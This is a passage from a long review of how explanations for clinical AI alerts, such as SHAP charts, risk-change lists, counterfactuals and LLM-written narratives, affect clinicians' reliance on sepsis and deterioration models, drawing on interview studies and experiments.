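| Correct alerts acted on (of 20) | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| False alerts acted on (of 80) | 40 | 56 | 32 |
| All alerts acted on | 50 | 70 | 48 |

The explanation in the middle column helps four more patients who are deteriorating, but staff also respond to 16 more false alerts. The explanation in the last column helps six more patients and saves staff time, although it slightly reduces acceptance. If researchers measure only how often staff accept alerts, the explanation in the middle column looks more successful. They can't distinguish these outcomes unless they separate correct alerts from false ones.

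The effect of an explanation is also hard to separate from the effect of how it looks. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts of feature attributions, but several found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared this up. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for people with the nerve disease ALS, also concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. These clinicians needed help reading the chart, which is part of the understanding step.

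*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) reports experiments with medical students and members of the public that were designed to separate the effects of content and format. Participants said they understood and trusted explanations from a method called Occlusion-1 more than those from SHAP. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. They concluded that people were probably responding to the text more than to the method.

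This complicates any test of the Toronto claim. If clinicians respond better to a chart with a written clinical explanation than to the chart alone, the reason might be the medical content or that words are easier to read. A fair comparison would give one group the sentence about bisoprolol and bleeding, and another group a sentence of the same length that only restated the score. The experiment would also need both correct and incorrect alerts.

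### Problems that an explanation can't repair

Clinicians may also hesitate because the alert is inaccurate, arrives late or leaves out important facts about the patient. They might ask for an explanation in any of these cases, but an explanation wouldn't solve the problem.

Epic's sepsis model is an example of poor accuracy. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's predictions partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions. If a doctor has ordered a blood culture and then receives an alert based partly on that order, an accurate explanation of the alert will give her no new information about the patient and will at best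 help her dismiss the alert faster.

According to the article, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, as much because of alert fatigue and the extra work as because of the model. A hospital in this position could check what happened to the patients whose alerts staff dismissed. If nearly all those alerts were false, a more persuasive explanation would do harm. If many were correct and arrived early enough to make a difference, it would be more plausible that staff had lacked a reason to believe them.

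*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* also concludes that the use of a prediction tool depends more on its clinical performance and on people's existing attitudes than on how its explanations look. Two weaknesses in the study could have hidden a benefit. Some participants may have rushed through the questionnaire, and the patients were artificial, so participants couldn't compare an explanation with what they saw at the bedside.

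A model's accuracy may not be enough to persuade clinicians either. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* tested a model for an irregular heart rhythm and found no difference between two groups of cardiologists in how much their diagnoses improved. The researchers took this as a sign that cardiologists trust their own experience when a model disagrees with them. They suspect that knowing the model was more accurate may not have changed the cardiologists' minds, and argue that clinicians need to understand why a model reached its conclusion. This interpretation is reasonable, but pride or habit could also explain why experts stick to their own opinion.

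An accurate, well-explained alert can still be useless if it comes at the wrong time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians evaluated 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the others said an alert had led to a change in the patient's care. The review suggests that usefulness depends on timing, how specific the alert is, how well staff know the model and whether the alert fits with what they see at the bedside. Nurses may have reported more changes because they could still respond by watching the patient more closely, whereas doctors had often already started treatment, such as antibiotics, and had little use for an explanation of why the patient probably had sepsis.

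A clear display can partly make up for missing context. An explanation can't show what the score would have been if the model had included a patient's usual blood pressure or recent stroke, but it can list what the model didn't use, as the Toronto clinicians wanted. A nurse who reads "this score does not take account of medicines" at least knows that she has to consider them herself.

A colleague can sometimes fill the gap better than software. In the Sepsis Watch programme, a separate nurse reviews the alerts. Its developers simplified the display from a continuous risk score to three brightly coloured categories. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the nurses who monitored the display liked the layout and passed their own assessments on to emergency physicians. The physicians therefore heard about the risk from someone they could question. Schwartz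 and colleagues, citing the same study, report that even physicians who didn't trust the model's output said they watched the patient more closely afterwards.

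## Choosing the explanation to add

A hospital can choose among several kinds of explanation for its software's alerts. The software can list the measurements behind the score or its latest rise, show how reliable the estimate is, or show what happened to similar patients. It can also show what would have prevented the alert, use a model simple enough to read, or describe the reasons in words. These explanations answer different questions, so an accurate one can still be useless to a nurse who wanted to know something else.

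### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, the most common kind of feature attribution, divides the gap between a patient's score and the model's average prediction among the patient's measurements. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model uses only breathing rate and oxygen need, and its average prediction is 2%. The software combines the patient's real breathing rate with oxygen needs from other patients and averages the predictions. The estimate rises to 5%, so breathing rate gets three percentage points. Adding the patient's real oxygen need raises the estimate to 12%, so oxygen need gets seven. This split depends on which measurement was added first, so the software repeats the calculation in the other order and averages the two results for each measurement.

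| Order | Start | After one measurement | After both | Points for breathing rate | Points for oxygen need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, then oxygen need | 2% | 5% | 12% | +3 | +7 |
| Oxygen need, then breathing rate | 2% | 4% | 12% | +8 | +2 |
| Average | | | | +5.5 | +4.5 |

The same rule works for any number of inputs:

contribution of an input = average, over all orders, of (estimate with that input and those before it − estimate with only those before it)

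Ten inputs can go in about 3.6 million orders, so in practice the software takes shortcuts or tries a sample of them.

Neither measurement alone took the estimate above 5%, and half of the ten-point gap comes from having both. SHAP splits that shared half between them, so the clinician sees what look like two separate, moderate problems. The list still looks complete because the contributions always add up to the whole gap. The borrowed values are another problem because, when two measurements normally move together, the software may test combinations that no real patient has. Other attribution methods divide the same score differently, and their lists can disagree.

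The Toronto clinicians expected to see which inputs mattered for the individual patient and which mattered across all patients. Brankovic and colleagues produced both for their Australian alert model. They ranked the inputs overall by averaging the size of each one's contribution over many patients, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the score. This ranking could help a committee decide whether to buy a model, but it can't explain why a particular patient triggered an alert. Clinicians also ask some general questions about how a model works. A physician interviewed by Schwartz and colleagues wanted to know whether CONCERN used only the last nursing note or the last three. The answer is the same for every patient, so it belongs in clinicians' training rather than in the alert.

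Clinicians have little use for a list of reasons they already know. A senior nurse told Rahman that length of stay adds little as a reason, because everyone knows that patients who stay longer have more complications. Ten of the 14 clinicians in that study preferred explanations they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, to routine facts like this.

### What clinicians changed about the list

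Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, asked 21 clinicians from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh to criticise five ways of showing SHAP values for a model that predicted death in hospital. The clinicians met in three groups, each for about an hour and a half. The model used 146 inputs, many of them versions of the same measurement, such as the latest creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and its rise since the lowest value.

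They all preferred percentages to odds, and they wanted related inputs grouped together. Grouping is easy with SHAP because the contributions add up. Grouping shortens the list a great deal, but it can hide conflicts between inputs. If a low blood pressure adds four points and its recent recovery subtracts three, the group shows only +1.

Nurses tended to want a fixed, simple chart with information that would help them step in or justify calling a doctor. Physicians wanted to explore the explanation and use it to decide which patients to see first. To meet both needs, the researchers designed a bar chart of grouped measurements that expands when the user points at a bar. They chose bars partly because some clinicians found the force plot confusing, although clinicians in the later intubation survey read force plots well.

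The clinicians relied heavily on the measurements shown beside the chart. An entry such as "creatinine change from minimum > 0.35" made sense to them only when they could see the current value, the lowest value and the size of the rise. They also used graphs of past measurements to spot errors and see what was normal for the patient.

Treatments also mattered, because a low consciousness score may raise the predicted risk sharply but means little if the patient is sedated and paralysed. Barda and colleagues left treatments out of the final display because they assumed the hospital's record system would show them. A nurse might then see the low score at the top of the list while the sedative was listed on another page.

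The study shows what one convenience sample, recruited through one author's professional contacts, found confusing or missing. The researchers didn't test whether the final display improved anyone's decisions.

### Explaining why the risk went up

The Pittsburgh clinicians also asked for risk trends, because a recent rise might matter more than a score that had been high for days. An ordinary SHAP list doesn't explain a rise, because it compares the patient with the average patient rather than with the same patient earlier that day.

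The following patient is invented. The hospital's threshold is 20%, so his nurse gets no alert at 08:00 but gets one at noon.

| | 08:00 | 12:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Age and kidney disease | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Breathing rate | +1 | +7 | +6 |
| Oxygen need | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Other inputs | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Predicted risk | 14% | 22% | +8 |

An explanation of the noon score ranks age, kidney disease and breathing rate joint first. The nurse has known about the first two since the patient was admitted, and she can't do anything about either. The list of changes shows only breathing rate (+6) and oxygen need (+2), so she knows to count his breaths, check his oxygen and listen to his chest.

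However, the list of changes leaves out the 14% risk he already had at breakfast, which is nearly two-thirds of the total. A doctor who has never met him needs to know about the kidney disease, so the ordinary list should still be available.

The result also depends on the starting time. If the software compares the noon score with the one from five minutes earlier, it may find almost no change. Comparisons this short may never show a large change in a patient who gets slowly worse over two days. The most useful starting time is probably when this clinician last reviewed the patient, if the record system can identify that time.

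Real lists are also messier than this one. SHAP divides the effect of a combination of inputs among those inputs, so the points for age can go up when the breathing rate does. The software might then list age as a reason that a man's score rose over four hours, even though his age had barely changed.

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, tested several ways of explaining a rise directly. Their best method invents a version of the patient's record in which nothing has changed since the clinician's last visit. The software then moves step by step from the invented values to the real ones, measuring at each step how sensitive the predicted risk is to each measurement:

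contribution to the rise = (new value − old value) × average sensitivity along the way

The researchers use temperature to show why the steps in between matter. If a patient already has a temperature of 38.9°C, a slightly higher or lower reading may hardly affect the risk. But the risk rose earlier, when the patient's temperature crossed the threshold for fever on the way up from 36.7°C.

To test the methods, Hardt and colleagues used intensive-care records and assumed that a doctor had reviewed each patient 12 hours after admission. An alert followed if the predicted risk of dying in hospital rose by at least half, to 20% or more, within the next 12 hours. Each method picked three new test results or vital signs to explain the rise. For 40 alerts, one intensive-care doctor and two medical students judged whether each value was a sign that the patient had got worse.

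| Method | Values the raters accepted |
|---|---|
| Random choice from recent results | 24% |
| Attention weights from a neural network | 33% |
| Statistical scores for how risky a value usually is | 52% |
| Comparison with the patient's earlier values | 57% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the best method runs from 47% to 68%. Even at 57%, these raters would find only about 1.7 of every three values convincing. In a separate test on kidney injury, where the definition of the condition determines which measurements are correct, the same method ranked a correct one first in 55% of cases.

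The methods gave different explanations when the predicted risk of death for one patient with suspected sepsis rose from 62% to 86%. A statistical method selected a temperature of 39.3°C, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The temperature and urine output were convincing, but both had been abnormal before the rise. The oxygen level was an odd choice. The researchers suspect the method linked it to risk because patients on ventilators often have such high readings. The comparison with earlier values selected the low urine output and two blood pressures, and the raters accepted all three. Neither pressure would have been alarming in most patients, but the diastolic pressure had dropped from 72 to 55 and the mean from 95 to 74.

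Hardt and colleagues removed many inputs before the methods chose any. They left out drugs because a drug for shock, for example, is associated with a high risk of death even though it reduces that risk. They also left out tests that models often use but doctors find hard to interpret. These choices make the list easier to read, but it no longer covers everything that contributed to the score.

A more serious limitation is that one model produced the alerts and others produced the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation may therefore not match the reason for the alert. A nurse could still benefit from hearing that the blood pressure has dropped, but a list from a different model may not help her tell whether the alert is based on a mistake. Hardt and colleagues left open whether their explanations would help clinicians recognise false alerts.

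### Confidence, similar patients and what-ifs

Some explanations help clinicians judge how far to rely on the score. Developers can estimate the confidence of a single prediction by training several versions of the model on different samples of patients and measuring how much their predictions for the same patient vary. They can also check how much of the patient's data is missing and whether the training records include similar patients.

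The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed saw a confidence score as a kind of explanation. They also suggested that the software report a result only when the model was very certain. That would reduce the number of alerts, but the model is likely to be least certain about unusual patients and those with missing measurements. Clinicians would then get no alerts about these patients, even though a nurse could often supply a missing measurement in two minutes. A confidence score also doesn't help someone who believes the alert and wants to know what is wrong with the patient.

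Software finds similar patients by turning each record into a long list of numbers and looking for the records whose numbers are closest. It can then show the clinician a few of those patients or count their outcomes. The Toronto clinicians saw a use for this in diagnosis, but it didn't appeal to them in intensive care and the emergency department, where time was short. Reading three short case histories takes about a minute, and then the clinician has to decide whether those patients are comparable to the current one.

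Comparing a patient with similar past patients is difficult because very different illnesses can lead to cardiac arrest, and patients with almost the same illness can have different outcomes. The software may also measure similarity differently from how a clinician would judge it. Some of the Toronto clinicians mainly wanted to know what doctors had done for the similar patients and how it had turned out, which is a question about treatment.

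A what-if explanation, which researchers call a counterfactual, describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. The software searches for the smallest change that takes the score below the threshold. For the invented patient, it might find that the alert would not have fired if his breathing rate had been 22 instead of 28. If his nurse then counts his breaths and gets 20, she knows that the alert depended on a wrong measurement.

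But she could also read the sentence as advice to slow his breathing. An opioid would do that, but it could kill him. The model has learned that patients who breathe more slowly tend to do better, but slowing a patient's breathing doesn't necessarily make them safer. Unless the developers exclude changes nobody can make, the search can also produce useless answers, such as that he would be fine if he were twenty years younger.

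Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that when clinicians in intensive care have extremely little time to act, what-if explanations and examples of similar patients are not informative and overload them. They were probably thinking of tools that a clinician has to explore. One sentence about a doubtful measurement takes about five seconds to read, and their interviews don't rule out that it would help.

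### Models simple enough to read

A hospital doesn't need a separate explanation if it uses a model that people can follow. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* gives the example of charts that family doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. The doctor finds the patient's age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol on a coloured grid and reads off a risk band. The doctor can also see which neighbouring square the patient would be in after giving up smoking.

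The points-based scores on hospital wards work in much the same way. The calculation is also the explanation, so the two can't differ, and anyone can check it by adding up the points again. But a simple model is less accurate if it leaves out trends and combinations that matter. If that doubled the false alerts, staff would have many more unnecessary alerts to deal with, even though each came with a clear explanation.

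Even a readable model can include more detail than clinicians want. A senior intensive-care clinician in Toronto wanted to know the equation and its weights, but said too much detail wouldn't help.

Some developers train a simple model to imitate a complex one, then show clinicians the simple one as the explanation. If the two models agree on 95% of patients, then for the other 5% the clinician gets a clear account of a score that the complex model didn't give. These are likely to be the unusual patients, for whom an explanation matters most.

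### Explanations in words

A clinician given a list of numbers still has to work out what they mean together. An explanation can instead use words from the patient's notes. *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes a program that does this for pCART, a model that predicts deterioration in children. The researchers used records of 39,406 admissions to a children's hospital in Wisconsin. They trained a second model to predict, from the notes for the 12 hours before each pCART score, whether pCART would flag the child. The program highlights the phrases that contributed most to that prediction, such as "grunting" and "rapid breathing".

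A clinician could read three such phrases in a second or two, and a colleague would mention the same sort of thing. But the second model learned which words tend to appear when pCART raises an alert, not how pCART calculates its score, so "grunting" may be a good reason to worry about the child without being the reason for the score. The highlighted phrases also included "fall risk", which does little to explain why a child might be deteriorating.

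The second model had an AUC of 0.805, so given one child with an alert and one without, it would rank them wrongly about one time in five. The AUC measures how well the model predicts alerts, not how well it chooses phrases. To support the phrases, the researchers rely on face validity, meaning that sample explanations looked sensible. Hardt and colleagues tested attention weights, a related technique for test results, and their raters found them little better than random choice. The technique may work better on text, but raters should test the phrases in the same way.

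Large language models can write whole explanations. In Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, a prediction model predicts whether a psychiatric patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. A language model then writes a narrative from the SHAP values, figures for the whole patient group and details about the patient. The group figures help because a reader can better interpret a contribution of four points if they know how often patients with that feature return.

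Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, tested whether SHAP values improve the text a language model writes. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to interpret data from 120 intensive-care patients and suggest tests, treatment and follow-up. In one version the model received only the measurements, and in another it also received the predicted risk of death and the SHAP values. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the results from 0 to 100.

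| Instructions to GPT-4o | Measurements only | With predicted risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| Detailed, over five turns of conversation | 88.6 | 89.8 |

Better instructions improved the score far more than the SHAP values did. With the best instructions, GPT-4o wrote nearly as good a report without any information about how the prediction model had reached its result. Much of such a report is therefore the language model's interpretation of the patient's data. That interpretation may be useful, but a clinician who mistakes it for the reason behind the alert will think that separate evidence supports the alert, when both are based on the same data.

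The reports were also long. In a later comparison of eight language models, GPT-4o produced about 3,200 tokens per patient, or roughly 2,400 English words, which would take ten minutes to read. The models took 18 to 97 seconds to write their reports. Newer models may be faster, but a hospital should still send the alert immediately and add the report when it is ready.

Yeh and colleagues checked the automatic grader against six clinicians on 90 reports, and the scores agreed very closely. But each score adds up 25 items, from accuracy to completeness, so a report could score 90 and still contain a dangerous sentence. Hospitals also need to know what share of explanations contain a statement that is false or that the patient's data don't support. On the invented ward, which has 1.8 alerts a day, a 2% share would mean staff read about 13 faulty explanations a year.

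In Ahmed and colleagues' system, a language model also sorted patients' main complaints into five categories, such as pain or injury, which the prediction model then used. They report that it sorted 88.2% of the complaints correctly. So for about one patient in eight, a narrative could accurately describe the prediction model's input and still give the wrong type of complaint.

Errors still need to be counted even when clinicians approve of an explanation, because a fluent explanation could raise trust just as much when it is wrong. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written from SHAP values increased their trust in a model that reads heart rhythms, and nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The researchers call the survey formative and say it isn't clinical validation.

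The evaluation in *ClinicRealm* comes closer to what a hospital needs. Experts saw the patient's data next to the language model's full explanation and rated the explanation's accuracy and safety separately from its completeness and clarity. But they also saw the patient's outcome, which makes a bad explanation easier to spot than it would be on a ward.

Some developers try to prevent errors by limiting what the language model may write. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, the language model received only the predicted probabilities and SHAP values, with instructions not to add diagnoses, treatments or causes. This should prevent many invented statements, but it would also rule out the most useful part of the sentence about the man with the hip replacement, which linked his faster heart rate and falling blood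 pressure to possible bleeding. Without such links, the paragraph only repeats what a list could show and takes longer to read.

The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* suggests a compromise in which the language model would draw on verified SHAP values and medical statements prepared by experts, and the system would record the sources for each sentence. A hospital's surgeons could approve the statement about bleeding once, and the software could use it whenever both changes appeared after an operation. Somebody would have to write and maintain these statements, which would cover only the patterns their writers had anticipated.

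### Which information changed clinicians' reasoning

A better test of an explanation is whether it affects how clinicians think about a patient. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) first followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. The lead author had also run the earlier study in which clinicians ignored advice on sepsis or negotiated with it. In the new study, the researchers divided the information on the screen into eight kinds and studied the effect of each.

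In one study, 25 doctors training as intensive-care specialists thought aloud about four difficult sepsis cases from real patient records. Each doctor decided one case without the software and three with different versions of it. For each case, the software found the 100 most similar patients and drew all its information from them.

| Information shown | How it affected the doctors |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | No effect that the researchers could see |
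| Features that set the patient apart | Led doctors to look into findings that contradicted each other |
| Risk score | A high or low score could confirm a plan; a middling one encouraged a small trial treatment to learn more |
| Difference in risk between treatments | Helped doctors choose between plans, or showed that the choice mattered little |
| How often other doctors had chosen a plan | A common choice reassured them; a rare one made them think again |
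| Whether most doctors had chosen the same plan | Settled some close decisions; without a consensus, doctors felt free to choose |
| Mention of a possible treatment | Made doctors consider it |
| Recommended plan | Doctors adopted it, adjusted it or found reasons against it |

Just mentioning a treatment had a large effect on whether doctors considered it. For one patient who had received a lot of fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) on the screen considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six doctors who worked without the software considered them. One doctor said they wouldn't necessarily have thought of diuretics.

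The unusual features worked differently. For another patient, the software displayed a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. But a recent scan had found no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the message spent extra time on the contradiction, decided the old problem had gone, and became more willing to give fluids. The message was useful even though it had seemed to be a reason for caution.

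The shared features, the study's closest equivalent to an ordinary feature list, had no visible effect. This fits the complaint that clinicians already know what such lists contain. However, the shared features always appeared on the same screen as the unusual ones, which may have drawn attention away from them.

The study also gives a reason to reconsider using similar patients as an explanation. The Toronto clinicians rejected them when time was short, but doctors in this study used a one-line count of what happened to 100 similar patients. Several preferred what one called "true data" to a recommendation. Their task was less urgent, though, because they were preparing for a ward round and did not expect a cardiac arrest within minutes. Some also got no answer when too few of the 100 patients had received the treatment they were considering.

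Counts like these can mislead. If patients who received diuretics survived more often, their doctors may have given diuretics to those who were already getting better. A popular treatment isn't necessarily a good one either. The researchers recorded how the doctors reasoned but didn't measure whether their decisions improved, so a kind of information that changed many doctors' minds may have changed some for the worse.

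The timing of the information also matters. Some doctors wanted to form their own view before seeing what was unusual about a patient, and to come back to the message if treatment wasn't working. When an alert is unexpected, the clinician already thinks the patient is fine, so that seems a good moment to show what is unusual or what has changed.

### Matching the explanation to the question

For a nurse who knows her patient, the list of changes is the most sensible explanation to show first, because it is short, leaves out what she already knows, and shows her what to check. If data are missing or old, a warning should appear beside the list. The other explanations can be opened with a click or kept for the ward round. This judgement is based on ratings, interviews and paper cases, so a hospital should test it on its own alerts.

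The reading times in the table are estimates at 240 words a minute. They don't include the time to think or to see the patient.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Reading time | Setting it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which measurements make this patient's score high? | 5 seconds for three items | A doctor who hasn't met the patient |
| Change in risk | What has changed since I last looked? | 5 to 10 seconds | A busy ward or intensive care unit, for staff who know the patient |
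| Confidence, with the reason for any doubt | How far can I rely on this estimate? | 5 seconds | Any alert that rests on missing or old data, or concerns an unusual patient |
| Similar patients | What happened to patients like this one? | 5 seconds for a count, a minute for three cases | Diagnosis, ward rounds and treatment choices without a clear guideline |
| What-if | What would have prevented this alert? | 5 seconds for one sentence, a minute or more to explore | Checking a doubtful measurement; exploring only when there is time |
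| Readable model | How does the model work out any patient's score? | 30 seconds, less with practice | Clinics, and wards where a simple model is accurate enough |
| Plain-language text | What could these findings mean together? | 8 seconds for a sentence, 10 minutes for a full report | One checked sentence on a ward; longer text for a planned review |

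## When the explanation misleads, and how to test for it

Suppose the man with the hip replacement isn't bleeding. His heart is racing because he is in pain, and his blood pressure reads low because the cuff is too big for his arm. The screen would still show his nurse the same convincing sentence about bisoprolol and early bleeding, and she might call a surgeon when he needed a painkiller and a smaller cuff.

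Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means dismissing it when it is right. A useful explanation would reduce both, but one that makes every alert more convincing reduces under-reliance while increasing over-reliance.

### How a good reason can support a wrong alert

Some people trust a prediction more just because it comes with a reason. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describe an earlier experiment on non-medical problems in which people moved further towards a model's answer when they saw an explanation, but a poor explanation moved them as far as a good one. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns of a similar effect in medicine. Health Exec's article on that paper, *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, quotes the researchers'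 term for the result, "ersatz understanding", which means a false sense of understanding the model better.

Clinicians can also mistake a factor that influenced the score for a cause of the illness. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that some correlations behind these explanations may be artifacts of the training data.

Different explanation methods can even give different reasons for the same score. For example, a model might predict a 12% risk if a patient's breathing rate, oxygen need, or both are high, and 2% if both are normal. Suppose each method explains the score of a patient with high values for both by comparing him with a patient whose values are normal.

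| Method | Points for breathing rate | Points for oxygen need |
|---|---|---|
| Start from normal values and add one of his measurements | +10 | +10 |
| Start from his measurements and make one normal | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, which averages over both orders | +5 | +5 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but a nurse who saw only the zeros would conclude that neither measurement mattered, even though together they account for the whole alert.

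In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues looked for such disagreements in models built from Australian hospital records. One set of models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. These were the five most important inputs according to three methods.

| Rank | SHAP | Weights in a regression model | Deep Taylor decomposition, a method for neural networks |
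|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen level | Oxygen level | Flow of extra oxygen |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of systolic pressure readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of vital-sign records | Number of breathing-rate readings | Number of vital-sign records |
| 5 | Lowest oxygen level | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen level |

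Only the oxygen level is in all three lists. Length of stay comes first in two of them and is missing from the third. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models, which were of several types. The lists also rank inputs across all patients and don't explain any single alert. But the researchers note that when two inputs rise and fall together, as oxygen level and extra oxygen often do, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. This would affect explanations of single alerts too.

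The intensive-care staff Rahman interviewed mostly tolerated conflicting lists as long as the alert was right. On a ward they would see only one list, with no sign on the screen that another method might have produced a different one.

### Biased models with heatmaps

If explanations protect against wrong predictions, they should help most when the model has learned something obviously irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease.

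Each participant saw two cases without a model and six with one. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. The heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted bones, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Clinicians don't diagnose pneumonia from bones, so the mistake should have been easy to notice.

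Without a model, participants were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's wrong predictions caused an 11-point drop without heatmaps, and adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. So the heatmaps didn't reliably help, but this experiment also gives no sign that they made over-reliance worse.

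Jabbour said the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A coloured collarbone shows which part of the image the model used, but the reader has to work out that the model was estimating age. A ward alert that listed "age 84" first would probably make the reliance on age easier to notice, but a nurse on a ward would have less time to think about it than someone filling in a survey.

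### Explained advice in intensive care

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each, on a computer. For each patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's recommended doses, or the model's recommended doses with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

The recommendation shifted the fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour on average from what doctors chose without advice. Adding an explanation, in the form of a plain list of inputs, made no noticeable difference. The shift in fluid dose was then 85 millilitres an hour, and the shift in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the list. This is evidence against the fear that any explanation makes people more compliant, at least for a list of this kind. Some doctors complained that the listed inputs made no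 physiological sense, which may be why the list had so little effect. As in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, agreement with the model doesn't show whether the prescriptions improved.

The same group then ran a study in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). The 38 physicians treated six patients each. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation beside it, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians also had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

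The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those who asked for senior help. In contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin problems in which only 10% of 50 family doctors correctly disagreed with wrong advice. The difference is probably due largely to how obvious the mistakes were. The unsafe doses in London were extreme, and one scenario proposed sharply increasing vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such doses may make physicians look better at catching errors than they are. The physicians also had unlimited time and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. A false alert on a ward is seldom so easy to spot. The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their caution was under-reliance.

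Half of these physicians also provided usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses these recordings in more detail. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice received 962 fixations on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 and 75.

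The researchers conclude that physicians didn't turn to the explanations much more when the advice was unsafe. But 94 is a quarter more than 75, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a real difference. A safer conclusion is that the explanations were not the main thing physicians looked at when they noticed something wrong. Physicians also didn't look back at the monitor or the chart more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already examined the patient, so they may simply have known that the dose was absurd.

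Both experiments also undermine the usual way of evaluating explanations, which is to ask clinicians whether they find them useful. Doctors' ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed explained advice in the 2023 experiment, or to how much they looked at each explanation in the simulation.

An explanation could also do harm by keeping a clinician looking at the screen instead of the patient. The London simulation can't test this because every recommendation came with explanations, so there were no unexplained recommendations for comparison. If an alert on a ward predicts a cardiac arrest within minutes, a nurse who spends ten seconds reading the explanation reaches the bedside ten seconds later.

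### Readers who already agree

Confirmation bias could make an explanation harmful even if every item in it is accurate. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* provides some evidence of this. In its experiment, twenty-three clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. They saw only a model's score and recommendation for the first five patients, then also saw how each input had contributed and where the patient stood among past patients for the other five.

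| Median time per decision | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician agreed with the model | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Clinician disagreed with the model | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

The researchers suggest that explanations reassured clinicians who agreed with the model and made those who disagreed think longer. Longer thought would be welcome, because a clinician who slows down before overriding a model may be checking it properly. However, the difference between 61 and 84 seconds could be due to chance. The explained cases also always came last, when participants were quicker with the questionnaire or tired of it. Participants saw the recommendation together with the case, so the times can't show who had already made up their mind.

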